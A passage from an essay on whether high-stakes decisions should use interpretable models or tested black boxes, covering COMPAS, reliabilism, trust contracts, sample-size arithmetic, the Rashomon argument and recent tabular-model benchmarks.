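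Much depends on what counts as the "same level of performance". A regulator could reasonably treat the three-rule list and COMPAS as equal, since the gap between them was so small. The right decision is less clear for a black box that is one point more accurate, or one that is better in one county and worse in the next. Somebody also has to look for a readable alternative, because the black box stays on the market if nobody has tried to build one.

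The weaker proposal deals with some of these problems. Organizations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then decide whether any extra accuracy is worth the loss of transparency. A seller could deliberately build a poor interpretable model to make its own product look better, but Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. That seems likely only if outsiders can get the data and build their own interpretable models, as they could with the Broward records.

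Reporting seems the better place to start, since it would produce the evidence a regulator needs to enforce a ban. Neither proposal would directly help someone like CK, who would still need a right to find out what the model did with her data.

### The double-standard objection

Judges and doctors are black boxes too. A judge can't report the brain processes that led to a ruling, and people's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that many demands for transparent algorithms apply a double standard. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, such as the seriousness of a crime, and nobody expects them to describe their brain activity. On this argument, a similar explanation should be enough from an algorithm.

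The Loomis case illustrates their point. The judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this, although nobody could check it. Nor did anyone ask how many months Loomis got for the seriousness of the crime and how many for his record. A company that defended its model this way would persuade very few people.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*. They argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and apply the argument to automated transport. An incident with Tesla's driving software suggests why vehicles are a favorable case for them. Buijsman (2026) recounts in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that the software classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. If a human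 driver brakes for a light, other people can guess what the driver saw and which mistakes the driver is likely to make next, because they have the same kind of eyes and common sense. Engineers need to know more about how software works before they can make such guesses about it, and every car that runs the software may have the same hidden fault.

Buijsman also replies that people may explain themselves imperfectly, but others can still judge the explanation when deciding whether to agree. Buijsman suggests that people probably developed the habit of giving reasons in important matters because it led to better decisions. This is plausible, but Buijsman offers no direct evidence for it, and the habit may have survived because it makes decisions easier to accept. A stronger point is that a stated reason can be useful even if it isn't what led a judge to a sentence. An appeal court can find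 that the reason is legally unsound or that the facts don't support it, and overturn the sentence.

That point also supports the use of opaque models. Buijsman argues that people need an explanation of the decision, and that a human who makes it for their own reasons can explain it without explaining the model. An opaque system could then support the decision-maker in other ways, as long as the human isn't just approving or rejecting its answer. The Wisconsin court asked for something similar when it told judges to give independent reasons for each sentence. But it still let them see the COMPAS score, which answered one of the questions they were deciding, so a judge could easily follow the score and find the other reasons afterwards.

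The objection mostly doesn't affect Vredenburgh's argument, which applies to any institution that people can't escape, whether software or officials make its decisions. If human decision-makers explain too little, they should explain more. The objection does succeed against anyone who would reject a black box for failing a test that the official it replaces would also fail, but it doesn't show that either should be excused from giving reasons.

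### Accountability and accuracy

A system can be more dependable when people can contest its decisions. Buijsman argues that contesting decisions corrects individual mistakes, and that investigating those mistakes helps developers prevent more of them. People can raise some objections by checking only the data, for example that a clerk entered the wrong income, but they can't challenge reasoning they haven't seen. Still, Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results overall, even though its decisions are harder to contest, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain.

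People can contest a decision most effectively when they can appeal to a fact. The Australians who received false debt notices could prove what they had earned in a given fortnight. Loomis could have proved that he had 11 arrests rather than 12, but not that he wouldn't commit another crime. Nobody can show on the day of the decision that a forecast is wrong, and a person imprisoned partly because of it loses the chance to disprove it for years.

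People also contest only the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a welfare office uses a published formula that gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, refusing 60 people who qualify and paying 40 who don't. If half of those 60 appeal and win, 70 mistakes remain, including all 40 wrong payments, because the people who received them have no reason to complain. A secret model that got 50 claims wrong would leave fewer mistakes even if the office allowed no appeals. But the people it wrongly refused would never learn why and would have no way to get their money.

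## The case for judging models by tested performance

Anyone who mainly wants fewer wrong decisions would choose the secret model, which makes 50 mistakes, over the published formula, which leaves 70 even after appeals. People who defend this choice can still value reasons, but they think people should rely on a model if it is right often enough at its job. Reading the model gives them clues about how often it will be right, but they would test it to find out, because a good test measures its performance.

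The idea comes from reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979 as a theory about human beliefs. On this theory, a woman who sees a cup on a table in good light is justified in believing it is there because eyesight is usually accurate in such conditions, even if she doesn't know how eyes work. Someone who believes it out of wishful thinking is not justified, even if the cup is there.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with espresso machines. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but only the owner of a reliable machine can expect another good cup tomorrow. Reliability also requires more than a good past record, since a model used only on easy patient cases may have a perfect record without being reliable. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) therefore prefers to define reliability by how often an algorithm would be right over an appropriate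 range of cases.

### Drugs that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients do better on these drugs justifies their use. According to Grote, the philosopher Alex John London was the first to defend medical black boxes this way, in 2019. London argues that causal knowledge in medicine is too limited for causal explanations to be a good guide, so hospitals should judge a model as they judge a drug, preferably by a randomized trial.

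Medical history supports this argument well. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients, believing this would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed they were wrong. Researchers also hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. In a large trial, the people who took them got more lung cancer and died at a higher rate, and the trial ended early. In both cases, a sensible explanation made a bad treatment look good. A readable model could mislead doctors in the same way if its rules sound like good medicine.

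In a randomized trial, chance determines who gets the treatment, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. A large enough difference in their health is therefore probably due to the treatment. London wants trials of models to measure patients' health too, since a more accurate diagnosis may not lead to better care. If a hospital randomly chose which patients' doctors would use a model, the results would reflect the model's errors, the doctors' failures to notice them and the time lost to false alarms, and nobody could learn all of this by inspecting the model.

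A defender of testing can also argue that the danger in the pneumonia case came from using the neural network to decide who would be safe at home, a question nobody had tested it on. Allowing hospitals to use a model only for decisions on which someone has tested it would have prevented this. But to test the network on that decision, the hospital would have had to send some asthma patients home and count the deaths. The doctors who read the asthma rule learned of the danger without risking anyone.

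Maya Krishnan goes further and questions whether there is an important black-box problem at all. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no clear meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other goals, such as justified beliefs or freedom from discrimination. They might do better to pursue those goals directly. Using the Broward County data, for example, researchers counted COMPAS's errors and found, without seeing its formula, that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Krishnan's argument is less persuasive when the explanation is itself the goal. CK wanted to know why the phone company had turned her down, and she could not have learned that from an error count.

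### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of a black box's opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person if that person doesn't know every element that bears on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if no human being could know them all. Humphreys thinks most scientific computing is essentially opaque, because it involves far more steps than anyone could check.

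If people had to check every step before they could justifiably believe a result, nobody would be justified in believing a climate simulation. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting Goldman's theory to computers, under the name computational reliabilism. On their account, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, and there are four sources of evidence that it is:

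- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its designers wrote down. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One team compared a simulation of an epidemic that follows individual Italians with another that tracks movement between whole populations.
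- A history of successes and failures with the methods in question.
- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the list to medicine and argue against relying on explanations. If a second program explains a black box with heatmaps, for instance, users need a reason to believe the heatmaps, and the second program may be just as opaque. Rudin makes much the same objection, which doesn't apply to rule lists and points scores because they need no second program. Durán and Jongsma also contradict themselves about transparency. They first say that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later propose it as an extra indicator of reliability and call it necessary.

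In more recent work, Durán requires more than a good test score. *Beyond transparency* groups the indicators under technical performance, links to established science, and scrutiny by a wider community through replication and debate. Durán illustrates the need for all three with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result was sound. Durán replies that the network has no connection to anything social scientists know about crime, and that Wu and Zhang therefore have no justification for believing its classifications.

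That conclusion is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with reliabilism. A network that could pick out convicted people from any new set of faces would be right most of the time, which is what Durán means by "reliable". A strict tester would say that Wu and Zhang needed a better test rather than a theory of crime. Shuffling the labels destroys every pattern that separates the two groups, including accidental ones such as a difference in how the photographs were taken, so researchers couldn't tell from the drop to 48% which kind of pattern the network had found. New photographs, taken in the same way for both groups, would have been a much harder test. Still, researchers can use a theory to decide which results to distrust before running that test.

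Grote argues that computational reliabilism is too vague to guide anyone. It sets no minimum accuracy for a medical model, and it defines a reliable model partly by comparison with an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor could qualify as reliable. Durán partly agrees, conceding that the account doesn't specify how much weight each indicator should get or what to do when indicators conflict.

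### Trust as a contract

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, offers a more exact version. Before asking whether a model is trustworthy, the user has to write down what they are trusting it to do. This "trust contract" names the cases the model will face, the tasks on which to measure it, and the result that counts as success. A hospital's contract might cover next year's chest scans from its own two scanners and require the model to miss fewer than 1% of tumors. The model's trustworthiness is then

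P(the model fulfills the contract | the evidence about its behavior).

A model can therefore be trustworthy for one contract and not for another. Evidence that it is trustworthy may come from a test score, from a proof that its design always treats an image the same way however it is rotated, or from reading the model. On this account, reading it matters only for what it shows about the model's behavior.

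Shen ranks people's access to a model on four levels. At level 0, they don't know it exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent, if at all. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any data, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Eric Loomis was at level 1. With level 2 access, his lawyer could have entered the same answers for a man and for a woman and seen how much being male changed the score. This kind of testing requires that people be able to run the model freely, but not that its formula be published.

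Shen claims that level 2 is both necessary and sufficient for judging trustworthiness, and that interpretability is neither. Shen argues that it is sufficient because fulfilling the contract depends on what the model does with certain data, and someone who can run the model on any data can measure that. Programmers don't rely on reading code alone once a program becomes complicated. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who once warned users about bugs in some code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it."

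The argument that running a model is sufficient has a gap, because a tester also needs to know which of the model's answers are right. The pneumonia team could have run their network on a million imaginary asthma patients without learning how many of them would have died at home. Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort in practice. The claim that running the model is necessary is also too strong, and Shen allows that reading may be enough when the model and the contract are simple. Anyone who reads the three rules from Broward County can work out the prediction for any defendant without running them. Shen's claim is most convincing for models too large for anyone to work through.

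### Three hundred clean cases

Suppose the contract requires a failure rate below 1%. A tester picks n cases at random from those the model will face, and the model gets every one right. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99^n. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 cases. A handy approximation is to divide three by the failure rate. If the model makes one mistake, the tester needs 473 cases to support the same conclusion. For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, even a clean run has to last about 30,000 cases.

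The 95% confidence means that a model that fails at least 1% of the time would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Shen's definition instead concerns the probability that this particular model fulfills the contract, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who initially considered every possible failure rate equally likely would reach 95% after 298 cases without a failure. A tester with good reason to suspect the model would need more.

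The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same source as future cases. Ten scans from each of 30 patients may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases if each patient's scans look alike. A new kind of patient can also invalidate the result. If 10% of next year's patients belong to a group missing from the test, and the model fails on all of them, the overall failure rate could be nearly 11%.

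A clean run, with no failures, also provides little evidence about small groups. If one patient in 20 has asthma, 300 cases will include about 15 people with asthma, and 15 correct answers rule out only failure rates above 18%. A seller can also get a clean run by testing many versions of a model and reporting only one that passes. If a company tests 20 versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 1% and each on a fresh set of 299 cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Durán warns more generally that developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

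### The clairvoyant

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man named Norman who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance. Through this power, Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he has no evidence that such a power exists or that he has it. BonJour thought the belief irrational, although simple reliabilism counts it as justified because a reliable process produced it. A doctor who follows an untested black-box model that happens to be reliable is in the same position as Norman.

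A record of tests would supply the missing reason. If Norman had written down 300 of his hunches and checked them against the newspapers, he would have good grounds for believing the next one, even though he would still have no idea how he did it. Durán and Formanek similarly say that a researcher who considers a checking procedure reliable must give reasons for thinking so, whereas traditional reliabilists don't ask people to show that the process behind a belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

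This answers BonJour but changes the theory. The doctor's justification now depends on evidence the doctor has or can ask for, as well as on the model's reliability. Advocates of readable models also say that users need reasons. The remaining disagreement is whether those reasons must concern how the model works or can concern how often it has been right. The Wisconsin judges lacked something they needed on either view, since they had neither the COMPAS formula nor a local validation study.

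### New hospitals

Grote doubts that trials can do as much for models as they do for drugs. If a drug trial includes enough people from every relevant group, doctors often assume that the drug will work about as well for patients elsewhere, though philosophers dispute how far this holds. But a model tested at one hospital may fail at another in the same city. A likely reason is that drugs act on people's bodies, which are much the same across hospitals, while models work from images and records, which depend on each hospital's cameras, lighting and coding habits.

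The obvious remedy is to retest the model at each hospital and whenever the equipment changes. This is practical for common conditions, but if a disease affects one patient in 100, a hospital would have to examine about 30,000 patients to find 300 who have it. Drug companies don't have to repeat their trials everywhere doctors prescribe a drug, so comparing models to drugs makes testing a model look easier than it is.

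Grote also objects that London's approach leaves doctors with little to do except defer to the model. This objection seems less serious, because a trial can measure how well doctors and the model do together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism to such teams by treating evidence of complementarity as one more indicator that their conclusions are reliable. Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. A hospital that adopted this standard would have to test its doctors along with its software.

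### Which cases the figure describes

Suppose a model is right about 98% of all scans, 99% of scans of women under 50, and 91% of scans from the hospital's older machines. If a 40-year-old woman is scanned on one of the older machines, her scan belongs to all three groups, so the model's reliability for her could be put at 98%, 99% or 91%. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it has troubled reliabilists since long before machine learning. Buijsman has argued that they need a method for deciding which range of cases to measure reliability over.

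Choosing the narrowest group, here women under 50 whose scans came from the older machine, leaves few test cases, and a group narrowed as far as possible would contain only the patient herself. Grote makes the related point that a model's overall performance may not establish that it is reliable in an individual case.

How often a model is right about the people it flags can depend heavily on the group it is used on. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network is wrong about 5% of people who are wanted or convicted and 5% of people who aren't. About 40% of the people in their photographs are wanted or convicted, so the network would be right about roughly 93% of those it flags. In a city where only one person in 100 is wanted or convicted, the same error rates would make it right about just 16% of the people it flags, and that is the figure the police would need.

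Shen's contract solves this in practice by making the user name the group. The user then has to know which differences between cases affect the model's performance, and test records may not show this if nobody recorded those differences. A hospital that didn't note which machine took each scan could never find the weak 91% result. Someone who knew that the model was sensitive to image sharpness would have a reason to start recording the machine.

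### Rare and terrible mistakes

Humphreys once expected science would have to give up on transparency and justify its computer results in some other way. In a 2020 lecture, however, he argued that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks because a model can make mistakes that are too rare to affect its success rate but so bad that people should stop relying on it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

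A contract can give a terrible mistake as much weight as a thousand small ones, which answers part of the objection. Finding such mistakes in time is harder. If one occurs in every 10,000 cases on average, a test of 300 cases has a 97% chance of including none.

Durán replies that a serious mistake needn't make people abandon an algorithm if they respond to it properly. They should first run the algorithm again to see whether the mistake was a random glitch. This will seldom help with a trained model because, as Shen notes, it gives the same output whenever it gets exactly the same input. If conditions have changed, for instance because travelers are wearing surgical masks, people can stop relying on the algorithm until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. If they have been relying on the wrong indicator, they should replace it with a better one.

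The most difficult mistakes come from something nobody thought to check. NarxCare, a program that scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán proposes that doctors and researchers debate such results and check them against the patient's history. That seems sensible, but somebody had to find out that the program was counting the pets' drugs, and a longer record of its successes wouldn't have revealed it.

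Another of Durán's examples makes it harder to separate testing from inspection. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, which had worked well on Ariane 4, failed because the number for the new rocket's sideways speed was too large for the space meant to store it. Durán says that formal verification, which means proving things about a program from its code, would have caught the error. So one of the reliabilists' own indicators of reliability requires someone to look inside the program.

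### Believing a result and acting on it

Even a thoroughly tested prediction may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns when a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the same prediction and say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors are justified in believing a reliable algorithm's result, but that they need to deliberate further with the patient or family before acting on it.

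*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that most people who use machine learning are already reliabilists without realizing it, and that this is a mistake wherever a decision needs a moral justification. A judge who imprisons someone needs more justification than "the model is usually right", much as a court wouldn't convict a man only because most men like him are guilty. The objection has less force when a model reads a scan, since the patient and the doctor both want the most accurate answer.

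### When there is too little to test

Shen calls interpretability unnecessary but identifies two situations in which it helps. When data is scarce, someone who understands a model can think up realistic cases that it would probably get wrong, without collecting thousands of real ones. When the contract is vague, a person may see that a model treats people unfairly before being able to say which definition of fairness it violates. Shen would still rather have users define the contract first and then build a model to fulfill it. This is good advice for a new project, but a hospital that has already bought its software can't follow it.

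Both situations are common in medicine, where data are often scarce and "safe for our patients" is hard to define precisely. Reading a model is also a better way to find out that it's bad than to certify that it's good. Shen gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes chocolate sauce by looking for spoons. The spoons are enough to show that the classifier will probably fail on sauce without a spoon, whereas a dozen sensible-looking features wouldn't prove that it works. A tester can then check this with a few dozen photographs of sauce without spoons, which nobody would have had a reason to collect before.

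## Do readable models predict less accurately?

Reading a model can reveal a fault that testers would never have looked for, but a readable model may still be less dependable if it makes many more mistakes to begin with. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a black box that misdiagnoses 500 of every 10,000 patients and a points score that misdiagnoses 700. The points score is more dependable only if reading it lets doctors prevent over 200 more mistakes than they could with the black box. If the two models were equally accurate to begin with, preventing even a few more mistakes would make the points score the better choice. The case for readable models therefore depends heavily on how much less accurate they are, and researchers have disagreed about that for 25 years.

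### Breiman's dilemma

In 2001 Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented the random forest, argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, predicted better, but doctors could not interpret fifty trees combined.

Rudin replied in 2025 that Breiman had compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. One was the linear model, such as logistic regression. A linear model of re-arrest must change its score by the same amount for every year of age, but the real risk falls and then levels off. An additive model, like the one with 46 curves for pneumonia, can follow that shape. The other was the decision tree produced by CART, a program Breiman and others published in 1984. CART chooses its splits by rules of thumb without searching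 for the best tree overall, so the B grade applied to CART rather than to decision trees in general. Computers can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes.

Breiman had already heard of a counterexample. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, found that models using between 27 and 36 facts about a borrower did equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin considers such results the norm, though Breiman called this one an exception.

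### Why noise favors simple models

Rudin's main argument uses another of Breiman's ideas. Breiman noticed that very different models often predict the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in some family for which

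error(f) ≤ error(best model in the family) + θ,

with both errors measured on the training data. If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

Outcomes are noisy when people with identical records turn out differently. Two defendants may have the same age and the same number of priors, and the police re-arrest only one of them. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe four steps that lead from such noise to simple models:

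1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
2. A flexible model therefore fits more accidents in the training data, and does worse on new cases than its training error suggests.
3. The analyst notices this when testing on data held back from training, and switches to a simpler family, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models come close to that family's best, so an even simpler one that predicts well is probably among them.

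A small calculation shows how noise blurs the difference between models. Suppose a complicated model would be wrong about 5% of cases if every outcome went the likelier way, and a simple model would be wrong about 10%. Now let 20% of outcomes go the other way at random. The complicated model's error rate becomes

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%,

and the simple model's becomes 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. With 40% noise it would be one point. The smaller gap is also harder to detect. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the complicated model's rate rises from 0.7 points without noise to 1.3 points with 20% noise.

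Semenova and colleagues prove versions of these steps under stated assumptions and check them in experiments. When they added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models was larger in simpler families. But "good" here means close to the best model in the same family, and the best model in a very simple family may still predict poorly. The third step is needed to rule this out. In that step, the analyst moves to a simpler family only if it does at least as well on the held-back data.

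Inferring that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model requires another assumption. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) assume that every complicated model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions. A big enough set of good models must then contain several simple ones. But if the assumption holds for even the best complicated model, a simple model can predict almost as accurately, however many other good models there are. They defend the assumption partly with a proof that a single tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees, which are small trees added together, each correcting the ones before it. The single tree is deeper than the trees it replaces, though, and could be too big to read.

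The argument is therefore a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

The source of the noise also matters. If nobody could predict the outcomes any better from the available facts, the three-point gap in the example is the real difference between the models. If the noise comes from mistakes in the records, the test understates the complicated model's advantage, which is still five points when measured against what actually happened. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, and they suspect that clerical errors cause some of the noise.

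### When an extra rule is worth adding

Anyone who uses a program to search for the best small model must decide how much extra accuracy justifies a larger one. In CORELS, the program that produced the three rules from Broward County, the user makes this choice by setting λ, a penalty added to a list's error rate for each rule. Similar programs for trees penalize each leaf. If λ is 0.01, twice the value used for those three rules, a further rule must cut the training error by at least one percentage point, or ten cases in 1,000. Suppose a list of five rules gets 30% of the training cases wrong, which gives it a score of 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. A sixth rule that cuts the error to 29.5% would raise the score to 0.355, so the program leaves it out. A rule that cuts the error to 28% would lower the score to 0.34, so the program adds it.

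The penalty is a sensible precaution with noisy data, because a rule that corrects three cases in 1,000 may well reflect chance. But it also excludes any rule that changes the prediction for fewer than 1% of people, even if the rule is right about all of them. If one patient in 200 has a condition that makes a drug dangerous, a program using this λ will never add a rule just for those patients. Leaving the rule out adds at most half a percentage point to the error rate, so hardly anyone would notice from the test results. Analysts can lower λ or give mistakes about these patients more weight, but only if they know about the condition.

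Newer programs can list all the models in a Rashomon set instead of only the best one. Rudin and colleagues show a set of 1,365 small decision trees for the COMPAS data. An expert could pick the tree that makes the most sense without losing much measured accuracy. But models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree about individuals. One tree may predict that a defendant will reoffend when another predicts the opposite, and a judge would have little reason to prefer either tree based on accuracy.

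### When the answer isn't noisy

Rudin accepts that the argument doesn't cover every problem. When a complicated rule settles the answer exactly, as in deciding whether a photograph contains a chair, few models come close to the best one, and a simple model is unlikely to be among them. This is why very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. Some problems with little noise are still easy. Almost any method does well on a well-known collection of handwritten digits, for example, because the digits are so distinct from one another.

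How noisy a problem is also depends on what data the model has. Deaths from pneumonia are hard to predict from 46 facts about each patient. Some of these deaths might become predictable if the model also had chest scans and nurses' notes, but using those would probably take a complicated model. A simple model that matches a black box on a table of facts might therefore still be less accurate than a black box with more data. A hospital that has the scans should also compare its simple model with a black box that uses them.

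### Results on tables of data

The favorite example of advocates for interpretable models is a credit dataset that FICO released in 2018 for a competition to explain black-box predictions of default. It contained 23 facts about each borrower. The organizers believed that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Rudin and colleagues report that two black-box models, boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, classified 72.3% and 72.2% of borrowers correctly, compared with 73.1% for logistic regression and 73.8% for an additive model made of several small scores, both of which are interpretable. The results varied by about two points from one part of the data to another, so these four models were effectively tied. A decision tree with only seven leaves also reached about 72%.

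One dataset can't show how common such ties are, but researchers have also compared black boxes with small readable models, each limited to seven leaves, rules or weights, on 90 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The best black box beat the best readable model on 69% of the datasets. The difference was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and the readable model won easily on a few others. The gap tended to be smaller on noisier datasets, as expected from the Rashomon argument. The comparison somewhat favored the black boxes, because it included up to six of them but only three readable models on each dataset, and the limit of seven excluded additive models with dozens of curves.

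*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports results at both extremes. The table below compares two kinds of simple model with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. The measure is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare categories as heavily as common ones.

| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person has a high income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
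| Whether a borrower is a good risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Whether a bank customer will leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Whether an email is spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| How acceptable a car is | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| What kind of forest grows on a site | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Which phase a gesture is in | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The better of the two simple models comes within about four points of XGBoost on the first four tasks, but trails it by 10 points on forests and 19 on gestures. The results for cars and bank customers support Rudin's complaint about Breiman, because logistic regression does badly on both while a decision tree stays close to XGBoost. Someone who had tried only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that these problems need a black box. But a tree is readable only if it is small, and the scores don't show how many leaves each tree had.

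### Boosting machines and foundation models

In large comparisons on tabular data, the most accurate readable models are explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are additive models of the kind Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. For years the main alternatives were boosted trees, but tabular foundation models now predict more accurately than both. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network that Prior Labs trains in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a new table in which some rows have known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes for the other rows without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 220 million parameters.

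TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks these methods by Elo rating, as in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the scale: an ordinary random forest is fixed at 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. For a lead of d points, the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In *TabArena* (2025), EBMs scored 1,292, compared with 1,489 for the boosted-tree program CatBoost and 1,569 for the leader, RealMLP, a conventional neural network. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a ranking from October 2026 in which EBMs score 1,254, CatBoost 1,400, TabPFN-3.5 1,859 and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, 1,957. The competitors have changed, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable, but the leader's advantage over EBMs has grown from 277 points to 703. On the newer scores, CatBoost should beat an EBM about 70% of the time, and TabPFN-3.5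 should do so about 97% of the time. The 1,254 is the score for a blend of several EBMs, which is harder to read than a single one. Without blending, EBMs score 1,220.

A model that wins 97% of comparisons on 51 datasets is almost certainly winning on some noisy ones. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks hadn't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't" therefore now looks too strong.

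Elo ratings, however, count a narrow win the same as a large one. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports average accuracy instead. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, EBMs averaged 86.5% accuracy, CatBoost 86.6%, and the foundation model TabICLv2 88.0%. TabICLv2's Elo rating implies that it would beat an EBM 85% of the time, but its average lead here was 1.5 points, or 15 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases. On three other collections of datasets, its lead over EBMs ranged from 1.4 to 5.1 points. These tests used at most 1,600 training rows, and the gap may be wider on larger tables, where a flexible model has more to learn from.

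### Readable models built on black boxes

Several recent designs try to get a foundation model's accuracy in a form that people can read. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make every prediction a weighted average of known outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

Each y is the outcome of a past case, and its weight w depends on how similar that case is to the new one. A doctor could look up the past patients whose outcomes had the most weight in a prediction. Miftachov and colleagues say their method performs as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, the method was between 0.5 and 4.7 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

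Their own method, TICL³, came closer, trailing TabICLv2 by 0.3 to 1.6 points and beating both EBMs and CatBoost on all four collections. It first fits one linear rule for all cases. For each new case, it then finds the 400 training cases that the foundation model represents as most similar, and uses them to correct the rule. On ten datasets, the single rule was right 76.1% of the time, and the corrected rules 89.9%. So most of the accuracy that TICL³ adds to a plain linear model comes from giving each case a different rule. In a hospital, a doctor can check the rule for one patient, but experts can't review all the rules before the model is used.

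The rule also doesn't show why the foundation model treated those 400 cases as similar. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a factor with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction, because it may have changed which cases the method chose. If a TICL³ rule gave asthma no weight, a doctor couldn't conclude that asthma had no effect on the prediction.

Elhadri and colleagues' network, XNNTab, has a similar weakness. It breaks a neural network's internal calculations into separate features, describes each with a short rule, and adds the features up to make a prediction. It scored 0.878 on forests and 0.634 on gestures, where it nearly matched XGBoost and did much better than logistic regression and the decision tree. But a forest prediction involves 115 active features on average. Although the sum is exact, the program writes the rules afterwards, so they are post-hoc explanations of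 the features and may be wrong. In the income data, one rule describes only 24% of the people who strongly activate its feature.

These designs recover much of the lost accuracy, but experts can't check them in full beforehand, as they could with the pneumonia model's curves.

### What to expect on different problems

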